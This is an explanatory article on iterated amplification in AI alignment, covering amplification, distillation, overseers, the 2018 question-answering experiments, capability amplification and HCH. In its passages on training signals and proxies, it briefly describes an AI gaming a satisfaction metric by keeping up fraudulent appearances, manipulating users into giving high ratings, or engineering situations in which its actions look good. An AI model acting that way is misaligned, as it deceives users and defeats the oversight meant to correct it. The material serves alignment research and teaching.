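# What "amplification", "distillation" and "overseer" mean in iterated amplification

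## The problem the approach addresses and the basic loop

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who worked on it at OpenAI, developed the idea in the 2010s. A person works with several copies of the current AI to produce better answers than one copy could give, a new AI learns from those answers, and the cycle repeats with the new AI in place of the old. Many writers call the method iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA, after the two steps of the cycle. Amplification turns a fast, weaker model into a slow, strong system, and distillation trains a new fast model on what that system does. The overseer is the person or system that supplies the training signal for the new model. Writers have used all three terms in more than one sense, and some disputes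 about whether the method is safe depend on which sense a writer meant.

### Where a training signal comes from

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well the system is doing. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can compute it for a game of Go, since the rules decide who won. A person can supply it for labelling images or driving, either by doing the task or by scoring the machine's attempts. But some tasks, such as designing a transit system, setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are too big for one person to do, or to take in well enough to tell whether an AI has done them well.

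Waiting to see what happens is possible in principle, as when several years of growth figures provide evidence about an economic policy, but a learner that needs many examples can't wait years for each one. In practice, developers tend to use a short-term proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are. Under strong optimisation, the proxy and the real aim can diverge. An AI that maximises reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The missing signal is therefore a problem for both capability and safety. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says that a system can't learn a task without a training signal and may learn something dangerous from the wrong one.

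Ajeya Cotra's guest post *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), which summarises Christiano's scheme, describes the same difficulty as a trade-off. Suppose a developer wants to train a personal assistant, and the learner could become far better at the job than any human if someone could specify the objective perfectly. Nobody can do that, so the developer has to choose from a spectrum of imperfect methods.

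Broad methods include reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which the reward depends on how satisfied the user is with the eventual consequences, and inferring the user's deep, long-term values from behaviour. These methods let the AI discover strategies that no human would have found. However, the objective is still a proxy, and optimising even an almost correct proxy could be disastrous. In narrow methods, the AI copies exactly how an expert does the task, infers only the expert's near-term aims, or receives frequent rewards for how reasonable each of its choices looks. These methods keep the AI close to known human behaviour, which makes misalignment less likely, though still possible, but also severely limits what the AI can do.

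The border between broad and narrow is less sharp than this suggests. One reader of Cotra's post asked whether an AI that earns reward for reasonable-looking actions might bring about situations in which some action looks especially reasonable, like a villain who creates a public threat to be seen defeating it. A reply proposed rewarding each step by the change in how good a person judges the situation to be, V(s1) − V(s0). But over a long run, all but the first and last terms cancel, so the AI is back to maximising the value of the final state, which is a broad objective. Having a person score every step therefore isn't enough to keep the training narrow. According to the defence that followed, it stays narrow because the AI adds up its reward over only a short time.

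Cotra motivates IDA by asking how anyone could build an aligned AI much more capable than the best humans if people can only align AIs that narrowly replicate human behaviour. IDA is an attempt to answer that question, but some researchers have never accepted it. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that such systems would ever be powerful enough to play an important role in the problem of superintelligent AI or in its solution.

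### One pass through the loop

In Cotra's example, a human, H, first trains an assistant, A[0], with a narrow method such as imitation. A[0] writes emails and puts together meeting schedules as H would. It has no ability that H lacks, but it runs much faster, and H can run many copies of it at once. So H has one copy find a time for a client's recurring team meetings, another handle the lunch order and a third handle the client's budget, and then combines their results. Cotra writes Amplify(H, A[0]) for the whole system of H, the copies and aids such as external memory. This system uses more resources and takes longer than A[0] alone, but it makes much better decisions.

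Amplify(H, A[0]) then trains A[1], which learns, again by narrow methods, to produce quickly what the larger system produces slowly. H then works with copies of A[1], that stronger team trains A[2], and so on. For safety, Cotra hopes that each copy of A[0] acts as a human assistant would, so that the team stays faithful to H's values, and that A[1] stays faithful too because the training introduces no new behaviour. Either hope could fail even if the other held.

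She also assumes that A[0] comes close to human-level skill, and acknowledges that this requires much more powerful imitation learning than existed when she wrote. One commenter called the assumption misleading, citing a discussion in which Christiano had said he would probably correct it. The loop doesn't need A[0] to be that skilled. Christiano and colleagues require only that a team of copies does somewhat better than a single copy, since even a ten per cent advantage gives the next model something to learn.

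Cotra condenses the procedure into pseudocode:

```
def IDA(H):
    A <- random initialization
    repeat:
        A <- Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

Amplify takes a human and an AI and gives back the slow team. Distill takes an overseer and gives back a fast AI, which has learned a task that the overseer already understands how to perform. (Readers have disagreed about which variable in these lines is the overseer.) Numbering the rounds turns the last line into a recursion:

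A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

The pseudocode starts one step earlier than the personal-assistant story. Its A[0] is a random model, and the first pass produces A[1], the assistant that H trains by imitation.

A random model looks like a strange place to start, and one reader suggested that the first line ought to be A <- Distill(H). Another replied that the two come to the same thing. If the assistants return gibberish, H can ignore them and do the task alone, so Amplify(H, A[0]) is in effect just H, and

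A[1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[0])) ≈ Distill(H).

Christiano and colleagues also start from a random model, and they describe the first phase as ordinary learning from an expert. In the first round, therefore, the model cannot learn a good answer to a question that H cannot answer unaided. It can learn one only in a later round, when its copies can handle parts of the question.

The model can then quickly become able to do the work of many people. A commenter on Cotra's post imagined H consulting two copies of the model in every round. If distillation were perfect, A[1] would do the work of one person, A[2] of three (H plus two stand-ins for H), A[3] of seven, and A[n] of 2ⁿ − 1. After ten rounds, the model would imitate a team of 1,023 people, although H never consulted more than two assistants at a time. In practice, distillation loses something at each round.

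### The analogy with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano and Cotra both explain the loop by comparing it with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind presented in October 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the program in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who will win. During training, the program chooses each move by running a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The search runs 1,600 simulations per move, each guided by the network, and usually settles on much stronger moves than the network's own first choice. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those of the search and its estimate comes closer to the actual result. The improved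 network guides the next round of search.

The search therefore amplifies the network, and distillation consists of training the network to imitate the search. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) describes a training target that keeps changing, because every improvement in the network also strengthens the search. The process ends at a fixed point, where searching no longer changes the network's choices in a way that it could learn. As fig points out in *fig's shortform*, the comparison would not work for the original AlphaGo, because that program used tree search only when it played, after its training was over.

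Even in Go, the distilled network was much weaker on its own than with search. In a tournament after 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the same network without any search had a rating of 3,055. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. A distilled assistant that works without its team could likewise be much weaker than the system that trained it.

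Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed the same pattern for the board game Hex and called it expert iteration. The slow expert is a tree search and the fast apprentice is a neural network. In their tests, the apprentice playing without search matched the tree search it had copied, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When they put the apprentice's network inside the search, the combined system beat the plain search in 97 per cent of games. The network made the search about twice as slow, but the extra computing time explains only part of the improvement, since giving the plain search twice as many simulations produced a 56 per cent win rate. The improved expert's lead over the apprentice caps the possible gain in each round, and the actual gain depends on how closely the new apprentice matches its expert. In iterated amplification,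 Amplify sets the cap and Distill determines how much of the gain is kept.

The analogy with AlphaGo Zero fails because iterated amplification has no equivalent of Go's rule for who won. That rule determines a winner even when both sides have played at random, and AlphaGo Zero learns from the result in every round. In iterated amplification, the standard for a good answer is implicit in how H breaks a question up and combines the subanswers, and nothing outside the loop checks the result. According to OpenAI, expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch.

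People disagree about how much this matters. In a 2018 critique on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky credits AlphaGo's alignment to its crisp formal measure of success. He imagines a network that plays somewhat better Go the longer it runs, up to some limit. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, runs the first network onward from there, and repeats the process. Without an outside measure of whether the play is still improving, this can only make the original network reach its eventual opinion sooner. Christiano, whose replies appear alongside the critique, agreed that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he expects that people will eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each has only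 a short time. Go provides no evidence for or against that. A commenter on Christiano's AlphaGo post agreed that the Go program is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable. The commenter said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments, which tried the loop on toy problems.

### Intent alignment and corrigibility

The method has no equivalent of winning a game to train towards, so it depends on a property that every round has to pass on to the next. Christiano calls this property alignment, or more specifically intent alignment, the term he used on the podcast AXRP (2021). *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator H if it is trying to do what H wants it to do. The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability, so an assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly believes H prefers them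 to oranges still counts as aligned.

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) defines corrigibility broadly, as an AI's disposition to help users find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in effective control. Others use the word more narrowly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), for example, is about goals that give an AI no reason to resist updates. Christiano prefers the broad sense for iterated amplification because he expects a corrigible system to keep correcting small drifts in its own values as it becomes more capable.

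### A template with two open slots

Wei Dai, in *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, found IDA especially confusing even by the standards of AI alignment, and thought more specific language would clear up part of the confusion. Some of the confusion comes from the scheme itself. Cotra calls IDA a template with "slots" for an Amplify procedure and a Distill procedure. When she wrote, nobody had fully specified either procedure, and both relied on capabilities that did not yet exist. She says it is therefore unclear what minimal set of properties the scheme needs to succeed. Whether IDA is safe, capable or affordable depends on which procedures fill the slots.

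## A fully specified version: the 2018 question-answering experiments

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues specified amplification and distillation precisely enough to run them on question-answering tasks. In amplification, H, a hand-written program that stands in for a person, breaks a question into subquestions, the model A answers them, and H works out a final answer from the subanswers. In distillation, A trains by supervised learning to predict the amplified system's answer. As of July 2019, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, knew of no other paper that had implemented the scheme.

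### Four processes that run in parallel

Every question in the experiments is about a context, a set of facts such as the list of edges in a graph. A takes in the whole context, but H never sees all of it. H can ask primitive questions, such as whether an edge joins two particular vertices, and get the correct answer immediately without going through A. All other subquestions go to A.

Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

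1. The system draws a question q from a fixed distribution and gives it to Amplify(H, A). H asks a subquestion q₁, receives a subanswer a₁, asks the next one, and after a set number of subquestions gives a final answer a. The system stores the transcript (q, q₁, a₁, …, qₘ, aₘ, a).
2. A second model, H′, trains on these transcripts to predict every decision that H made, meaning the subquestions and the final answer.
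3. The system draws more questions and answers them with Amplify(H′, A), where H′ takes H's place. It keeps only each question and its final answer.
4. A trains on those pairs by supervised learning.

H′, the "human predictor", is meant to save H's time. It only has to learn how to choose subquestions and combine subanswers, so Christiano and colleagues expected it to need much less data than a model that learns the whole task. But H can't supply all of that data at the start, because H's next step depends on the subanswers H receives, which change from gibberish to good answers as A improves. H therefore has to keep producing transcripts throughout training.

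The 2018 design has two amplified systems, one with H and one with H′, which clears up a confusion described in Issawiki's *My understanding of how IDA works*. In Cotra's account, a person is part of the amplified system, which makes it hard to see how the system could produce enough examples to train anything. In Evans and colleagues' account, the model learns from human demonstrations how to break tasks up, and the amplified system then runs by itself. The 2018 design uses both kinds of system. Amplify(H, A) produces a fairly small set of transcripts, and Amplify(H′, A) produces everything A learns from. A's overseer is therefore Amplify(H′, A). H affects A only through H′, so if H′ predicts H wrongly, A learns from the wrong prediction.

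The design also trains continuously instead of in separate rounds, so A[n] and A[n+1] are the same network at two moments in one training run. To keep the target from shifting too quickly, the amplified system uses an average of A's recent versions, taken over about 1,000 batches of training examples, instead of the latest version. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable.

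### Powers of a permutation, worked by hand

One of the five tasks, permutation powering, is simple enough to follow on paper. A permutation σ sends each item x in a set to an item σ(x), and never sends two items to the same place. Applying it k times gives σ^k(x). The model has to work out σ^k(x) for values of k from 2 to 63. H can look up a single step, σ(x), as a primitive question, and it follows two rules:

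σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

In an example with eight items, the smallest size in the experiments, σ moves them round a single loop: 1 → 3 → 6 → 2 → 5 → 8 → 7 → 4 → 1. The question is σ^45(1). Since 45 = 2 × 22 + 1, H asks A for σ^22(1), and a well-trained A returns 7. H then asks for σ^22(7) and gets 5. Finally, H looks up σ(5) and answers 8. This is correct because every eight steps lead back to the start, so 45 steps from 1 end where five steps do, at 8.

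A can only help with the 45th power if it can already answer questions about the 22nd. The 22nd depends on the 11th in the same way, the 11th on the fifth, and the fifth on the second, which H can work out alone with two lookups. Repeatedly halving any power from 2 to 63 and dropping the remainder reaches 2 or 3 in at most four steps, so five levels cover them all.

| Level | Powers A can answer after this level | What the amplified system needs | Subquestions in the full tree | Accuracy if level 1 is 99% right |
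|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3 | Two or three lookups | 0 | 99% |
| 2 | 2–7 | Two answers from level 1 | 2 | 98% |
| 3 | 2–15 | Two answers from level 2 | 6 | 96% |
| 4 | 2–31 | Two answers from level 3 | 14 | 92% |
| 5 | 2–63 | Two answers from level 4 | 30 | 85% |

(From level 2 upwards, odd powers need one lookup as well. The last two columns are worked out from the rules and are not experimental results.)

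At first, the amplified system answers only level 1 questions correctly, because it can do so without A's help. A learns those answers. H′ then gets sensible replies when it asks about second and third powers, so the amplified system starts to answer questions about powers 4 to 7 correctly, and A learns these answers too. By the end, A can answer σ^45(1) in one call, without any subquestions.

Errors also pass up the levels. Suppose A gives the right answer at one level with probability p, and its mistakes are independent. The amplified system uses two of A's answers to answer a question at the next level, so it is right with probability about p². A single mistake always spoils the result, because a permutation never sends two items to the same place, so a correct second step from the wrong item leads to the wrong destination. Two mistakes can cancel out, but with 64 items and random errors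 this happens only about once in 63 such cases. If A then copied the amplified system exactly, the next level would square the accuracy again. A 1 per cent error rate at level 1 would become 15 per cent at level 5, as in the last column of the table, and any mistakes A made in copying would add to that.

The measured curves follow this pattern with smaller losses. Christiano and colleagues found that, at every depth, A was less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating, which was in turn slightly less accurate than A was one level down. The errors didn't build up as in the table because no level stayed fixed at 99 per cent. Accuracy on squaring and cubing quickly approached 100 per cent, which raised the limit on accuracy at the next level, and this continued upwards while all the levels were still training. This depends on being able to correct mistakes at the lowest level. H's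 lookups were always right and its rules were exact, so more training could remove almost any error at level 1, and then at the levels above.

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, tried a loop without decomposition. Their small model answered problems slightly harder than those it had trained on, trained on its own answers, and then moved on to harder problems. For addition with the digits written in reverse order, a model that started with correct examples of up to 16 digits reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits, going up one digit per round. On multiplication and on finding the shortest path through a maze, accumulated errors made the loop fail until the researchers filtered the answers by length and by majority vote.

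These results also make the 2018 experiments harder to interpret. A model that has learned an easy level can sometimes answer questions at the next level correctly by extrapolating, so decomposition may not explain all of A's progress. Christiano's team compared their method with training on true answers, but that comparison cannot separate the effects of decomposition and extrapolation.

### Replacing the tree with a single pass

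A level 5 question unfolds into 30 subquestions if A answers none of them directly. The number roughly doubles with each level, and OpenAI's summary of the work describes the effort of piecing everything together by hand as exponential. Training avoids this exponential effort because the amplified system decomposes a question only one step at a time and leaves the rest to A. Rohin Shah's summary of the paper in the Alignment Newsletter presents the method as an efficient substitute for a huge tree of humans who pass subquestions to one another.

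A doesn't have to reproduce the tree internally. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as something to discard after training, and they expect A to learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. They consider this freedom important because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it whole. In the example above, counting round the loop of eight is a shortcut that isn't in H's rules.

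Later theory explains how one pass can be enough for permutations. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study a harder relative of the powering task, in which the model must apply k permutations given in its input, alternating with k hidden ones that it must learn. They construct a transformer (A is also a transformer) that does this with log₂(k) + 1 layers. The first layer takes one step for every item at once. Each later layer joins two stretches of equal length, doubling the distance covered, so six layers are enough for k = 32.

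How hard this is to learn depends on the training data. Wang and colleagues prove that if the data contains only full-length problems, a broad class of learners that serves as a model of gradient descent (the standard way of training neural networks) needs a number of examples or computing steps that grows exponentially with k. If the data also contains problems of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k, a polynomial number of examples is enough, whether the short problems come first or all the lengths are mixed together. In a small test, an ordinary transformer learned to compose four steps from 100,000 examples of mixed lengths, but failed when every example had four steps. All of these examples had true labels, so the results don't show whether a model can learn from answers it helped produce. They do suggest that easy problems help the learner even when correct answers to the hard ones are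 available.

Other trees don't compress so well. Evans and colleagues give the example of multiplying large integers. A person can break 384 × 19 into smaller products until only single digits and tens are left, but a small standard network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one call, even when trained on correct answers. More generally, they point out that a single call usually can't reproduce an exponentially large tree of calls. In such cases distillation can only approximate the tree's result, as in Go.

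### The five tasks and the results

In the other four tasks, H also has a simple procedure that would be very slow if it had to follow every branch.

| Task | Context at full size | Question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation of 64 items | Where does x end up after k steps? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | 64 definitions such as x := 3 or x := f(y, z), and a table for f | What is the value of x? | 6,000 |
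| Wildcard search | A function that gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six bits | What is the sum over all strings that match a pattern such as `0**1**`? | 10,000 |
| Union find | 64 vertices in separate trees, with one labelled vertex in each tree | What is the label in x's tree? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | A graph with 64 vertices and 128 one-way edges | How far is it from x to y? | 24,000 |

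In wildcard search, H fills the first asterisk with a 0, then with a 1, and adds the two sums. In shortest path, H has to find the first vertex on the way from x to y, and starts by asking A that same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking A again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and checks whether each candidate is next to x. If both are, H asks A about distances and keeps the closer one. If neither is, H falls back on a random neighbour. The subquestion is no smaller than the original, and the improvement comes from comparing two attempts and rejecting impossible ones. Delegation in these experiments therefore includes more than dividing a problem into smaller ones.

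Christiano and colleagues first trained A on small instances of each task. The size started at 8 and increased whenever A predicted the amplified system's answers with at least 85 per cent accuracy, until it reached 64. This curriculum is separate from the levels in the permutation example, which concern the power k, not the number of items. Ordinary supervised learning also needed a curriculum, even though it had the true answers. The rule for increasing the size didn't use true answers, only how well A matched its overseer. The accuracy measure excluded questions to which H had replied "?", its signal that the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, because A could have scored well by learning to predict those replies without being able to do the task.

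On all five tasks, iterated amplification came close to the accuracy of a model trained directly on correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown. It couldn't have been expected to do better, and OpenAI describes the goal as matching supervised learning with less information. The researchers knew direct solutions to all the tasks but pretended not to.

Amplification required less from the expert than supervised learning did. Supervised learning used tens of millions of labelled examples, whereas amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, at least 400 times fewer. The calls were also easier to answer, because H only had to take a problem apart or put subanswers together. A itself learned from at least as much data as the supervised model, training for slightly more steps on answers that the amplified system had generated.

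Generating those answers roughly doubled the computation per question. Each run of Amplify(H′, A) called both models between 3 and 10 times, but A trained on the resulting pair about 10 times before the system discarded it, so producing a pair took about as much computation as learning from it. If A had used each pair only once, generation would have taken far more computation than training. The researchers ran generation on a parallel machine, which kept the total training time the same. They also had A process each context once and then answer many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster. The computation amplification requires therefore depends partly on how much work the system can reuse, and it could reuse less in a task where every question needs its own long context.

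### The simplifications

The program that served as H could break up every question correctly. Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments do not show whether people can do this for interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier decompositions that people would produce. OpenAI had left people out because they would complicate the experiment, and planned to include them later.

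People may find decomposition harder than it was in these experiments. Halving an exponent always gives an easier question of the same kind, and three of the other tasks have a similar structure. Issawiki suggests that a real problem will often split so that one piece contains nearly all the difficulty. Splitting that piece again may take as much intelligence as solving it. Evans and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people can always reduce a task to slightly easier ones. They doubt that people's usual way of solving problems would give the most useful decompositions, even in mathematics, so researchers would have to find out which kinds help and train experts to produce them. The 2018 team also trained a new model for each task, whereas a general assistant would need one model that could handle many kinds of decomposition, including questions whose subquestions belong to a quite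 different subject.

Christiano and colleagues argue that real decompositions don't have to be neat, because a team made up of a person and copies of A needs only a small advantage. They sketch how a person might compare two designs for a transit system by asking subquestions about usefulness, cost and risk, each of which breaks down further, for example into likely delays or the disruption from construction. They also point out that organisations often outperform individuals, but the experiments didn't test whether a person working with copies of A would too.

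Training questions were also easier to choose in these experiments than they would be in real use. A has to answer subquestions well, as well as the questions people care about, so its training must include both. For permutation powering, the researchers divided the questions equally among the five levels. Halving a power always leads to the level below, so A was likely to have practised any given subquestion. With real questions, the designer would start with those of interest and have to work out what H might ask when answering them. If H asked something outside the training range, A would have to extrapolate, and its answer would go into the next training target without being marked as a guess.

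Distillation was also simpler than it might be in practice, because A learned by copying the amplified system's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead use the amplified system to define a reward and train A by reinforcement learning.

Training was stable on all five tasks, which is evidence against the worry that the loop might be unstable without an outside score. But the lookups always returned the truth and H always combined subanswers correctly, so the loop had a reliable target to converge to. These experiments don't show whether it would converge to anything good with a human H, who makes mistakes and has to weigh competing considerations.

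The experiments provide even less evidence about alignment. In the transit example, combining the subanswers means deciding which risks are acceptable and whose needs matter most, and Christiano and colleagues hope that A will learn to make such value judgements as it learns the task. None of the five toy tasks requires a value judgement. The score was the share of correct answers on test questions much like the training questions. This measures competence, and a model could reach the same score whether or not it was trying to do what H wanted. Shah called the paper his new favourite explanation of how iterated amplification works, but added that it covers one particular training method and leaves out much of Christiano's thinking.

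## Amplification: turning a policy into a better one

A policy is any rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as a trained model or one person's way of answering questions. Christiano originally defined capability amplification, in October 2016, as the problem of using a policy A to implement a new policy, A⁺, that is strictly better than A. In the later notation, A⁺ is Amplify(H, A). The original definition leaves the method open. In the 2018 experiments, amplification meant running a short program with rules for splitting each question.

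Whoever implements A⁺ may run any number of copies of A, let them communicate, duplicate a copy partway through its work, use other tools, and think about the problem directly. The only constraint is a time limit, which Christiano sets at a day for A⁺ when A takes a second. A⁺ can therefore use vastly more resources than A and still count as better. The process can also start from ∅, the policy that always outputs nil, in which case ∅⁺ is whatever people can do in a day without an AI.

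Christiano expected it to be easier to define a step from one policy to a slightly better one than to define good behaviour in general, because the step starts with an existing policy and allows plenty of time. One reader replied that the weaker policy contributes little by itself. Anyone who could improve policies without much time or computation could start with a random neural network and improve it repeatedly, so most of the help has to come from the extra time and computation.

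### Salt and sugar

In Christiano's example, H has 20 seconds to find out whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A can't answer this directly. H asks A how to quantify solubility, and A replies that you measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. H then asks how much of each dissolves in a litre, and A answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. H concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble, and this is A⁺'s answer.

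A could already give both figures, but it couldn't get from the question to the figures, or from the figures to a comparison, so H supplied those steps. If A hadn't been able to give the figure for salt, H would have had to break that question down too, or look the figure up elsewhere.

### Reachable policies

To work out how far repeated amplification can go, we need a way to order policies. Christiano writes A ⪰ B if people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation that might arise in practice. This ordering is only partial. If A is better at chemistry and B is better at law, neither A ⪰ B nor B ⪰ A holds. One commenter suggested comparing the policies' average performance over the situations people expect, which would make far more pairs comparable. But a policy with a good average can still give a disastrous answer to a rare question, so the resulting guarantee is much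 weaker.

Let 𝒜 be the class of policies that run efficiently, such as those that a ten-layer neural network can compute. A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if some intermediate B in 𝒜 is reachable from A and can itself reach C. In other words, a chain of efficient policies leads from A to C:

A → B₁ → B₂ → … → C, where A⁺ ⪰ B₁, B₁⁺ ⪰ B₂, and so on.

Each link leaves room for losses in distillation, since B₁ may be somewhat worse than A⁺.

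Christiano described the chain as one in which each policy is "no better than" the amplification of the one before. A reader pointed out that this is too loose in a partial ordering if it means only that the next policy isn't strictly better. A brilliant lawyer and an amplified chemist are incomparable, so neither is strictly better, and a chain could jump from the chemist to the lawyer even though nobody had built the lawyer. The formula A⁺ ⪰ C prevents this because it requires the amplification to be at least as good as the next policy.

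Another commenter pointed out a problem that this correction doesn't solve. A policy that falls short of A⁺ may respond better to the next amplification than one that matches A⁺ closely. For instance, a model that answers less accurately but explains its reasoning might be more useful in a team. A developer who knows that a chain exists therefore still doesn't know which of the many inferior policies to train next. Ordinary distillation aims for the closest match to A⁺, so it could produce a policy that isn't on the chain.

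An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into a lower part 𝓛 and an upper part 𝓗, such that no policy in 𝓛, once amplified, is at least as good as any policy in 𝓗. Any chain from 𝓛 to 𝓗 would need a link from a policy in 𝓛 to one in 𝓗, which the definition rules out, so every policy in 𝓗 is unreachable from 𝓛. Conversely, if C is unreachable from A, then putting A and everything it can reach into 𝓛, and the rest into 𝓗, gives an obstruction. Christiano hoped that researchers would keep improving amplification procedures and finding obstructions until they had a procedure that reached as far as some obstruction allowed.

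### A function that only H can compute

Christiano gives an artificial example of an obstruction. H's brain encodes a function f, which assigns a random but fixed value, 0 or 1, to every binary string. The only way to learn a string's value is to read the string to H at one digit per second, after which H will give the value.

Suppose the amplification procedure lasts 20 seconds. Let 𝓛 contain the policies that a program could implement with a table of f for all strings of up to 20 digits. The same table is enough to simulate H's part in the procedure, since H can hear at most 20 digits. Combining H with any number of policies from 𝓛 therefore produces a policy that needs only this table, so it is also in 𝓛. A policy that can evaluate f for strings of 21 digits is not in 𝓛, and amplification can't produce it from policies in 𝓛, even with more copies or more rounds. Splitting a 21-digit string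 into shorter pieces doesn't help, because the values of the pieces carry no information about the value of the whole.

How much this matters depends on what f contains. If f is noise, any other random bits would do as well. If it holds detailed information about H's values, Christiano thought the loss was tolerable, because an agent with only a rough understanding of those values could still avoid obvious disasters, leave people in control and learn more later. A commenter worried that a fast agent with a crude idea of what counts as terrible could do great harm while people were still formally in control. Christiano's worst case is that f holds knowledge of how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. An AI that learned this another way could outcompete the amplified one. The example represents any judgement that H could make only after taking in more material than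 the time limit allows.

### Unrolling the loop

Let H now stand for a person together with every tool other than A, and let F be a fixed amplification procedure, a simple computation that can call both H and A. Starting from the empty policy and assuming perfect distillation,

∅⁺ = F(H, ∅)

∅⁺⁺ = F(H, ∅⁺) = F(H, F(H, ∅))

∅⁺⁺⁺ = F(H, ∅⁺⁺) = F(H, F(H, F(H, ∅)))

Since ∅ does nothing, ∅⁺ calls only H. If we replace each call to ∅⁺ in the second line with the computation it stands for, again only calls to H remain. By induction, this holds for every round, so the definition no longer refers to the model. It describes an arrangement of copies of H that grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

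Christiano argues that, under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point Ω, which satisfies Ω = F(H, Ω). Ω has a short definition, but no computer could evaluate it in general. If Ω can't do a task, no number of rounds will produce a policy that can.

People can therefore look for the limits of the method without training a model. If nobody can organise copies of H to do a task, no amplification procedure can produce a policy that does it. In 2016 Christiano recommended studying human collaboration, for example by trying to organise people who each have an hour into a group that outperforms any one of them. He thought the problem suited philosophers better than machine-learning researchers.

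Real distillation is imperfect, so the trained model may fall short of Ω. It may also exceed Ω on some tasks, because networks can extrapolate beyond their training examples, as they did in the addition experiments of Lee and colleagues. But H's decompositions wouldn't explain that extra ability, and arguments about what copies of H would do wouldn't apply to it.

### HCH

The best-known version of this fixed point is HCH. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in January 2016) describes Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Yudkowsky suggested. Christiano considered HCH the best available way to precisely specify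 a person's "enlightened judgment".

One commenter pointed out that HCH is a family of systems, because the result depends on who the human is and how long each copy may think. The time a copy spends waiting for an answer doesn't count toward its limit.

Another reader asked how the process could ever finish. It can finish if Hugh answers the questions he is able to and splits the rest into smaller ones. If he passed every question on unchanged, the chain would never end. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would settle it and ask the machine to prove each one. The copy that receives the first lemma may need three smaller ones, and a copy further down writes out a proof. Copies can also report that they are stuck, or pass along a record of the questions above them so that others notice when a problem leads back to itself.

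If questions do lead back to themselves, H's behaviour no longer determines what HCH is. When Hugh forwards a question unchanged, the definition requires only that the machine's answer equal itself, so any answer works. A commenter worried about a worse solution, an answer so persuasive that anyone who reads it repeats it. Christiano agreed that HCH can have several solutions and said that ruling out a bad one would take work. Building up from ∅ avoids the ambiguity in the forwarding case, because the answer stays nil, but a model trained to approximate HCH in another way might settle on a different solution.

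Christiano also defines versions that someone could build. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. For a reinforcement learner, max-HCH is the output the learner chooses to get the highest evaluation from a human who has consulted max-HCH. Neither can be more capable than the algorithm it uses. He guessed that max-HCH could probably match its learner's full ability, but that HCHᴾ probably could not match its predictor's. Using P to predict the ideal HCH's output directly would generally be better than HCHᴾ, but it is harder to implement.

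### Weak and strong HCH

Weak and strong HCH are both branching trees of copies of H. In weak HCH, each question goes to a fresh copy, which receives it as text, answers in text, and then disappears. In strong HCH, H can ask the same copy further questions, and messages can contain pointers to other copies. A pointer lets H refer to something without reading it. For example, if a copy holds the index to a thousand chapters, H can pass on that copy's address as if it were a single word. Most writers mean weak HCH by "HCH", but Christiano later used the name for the strong version.

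Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured the difference with complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) treats H as an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. H can freely consult the model, which can be arbitrarily powerful. A proposal "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, H has some strategy under which an optimal model always gives the right answer.

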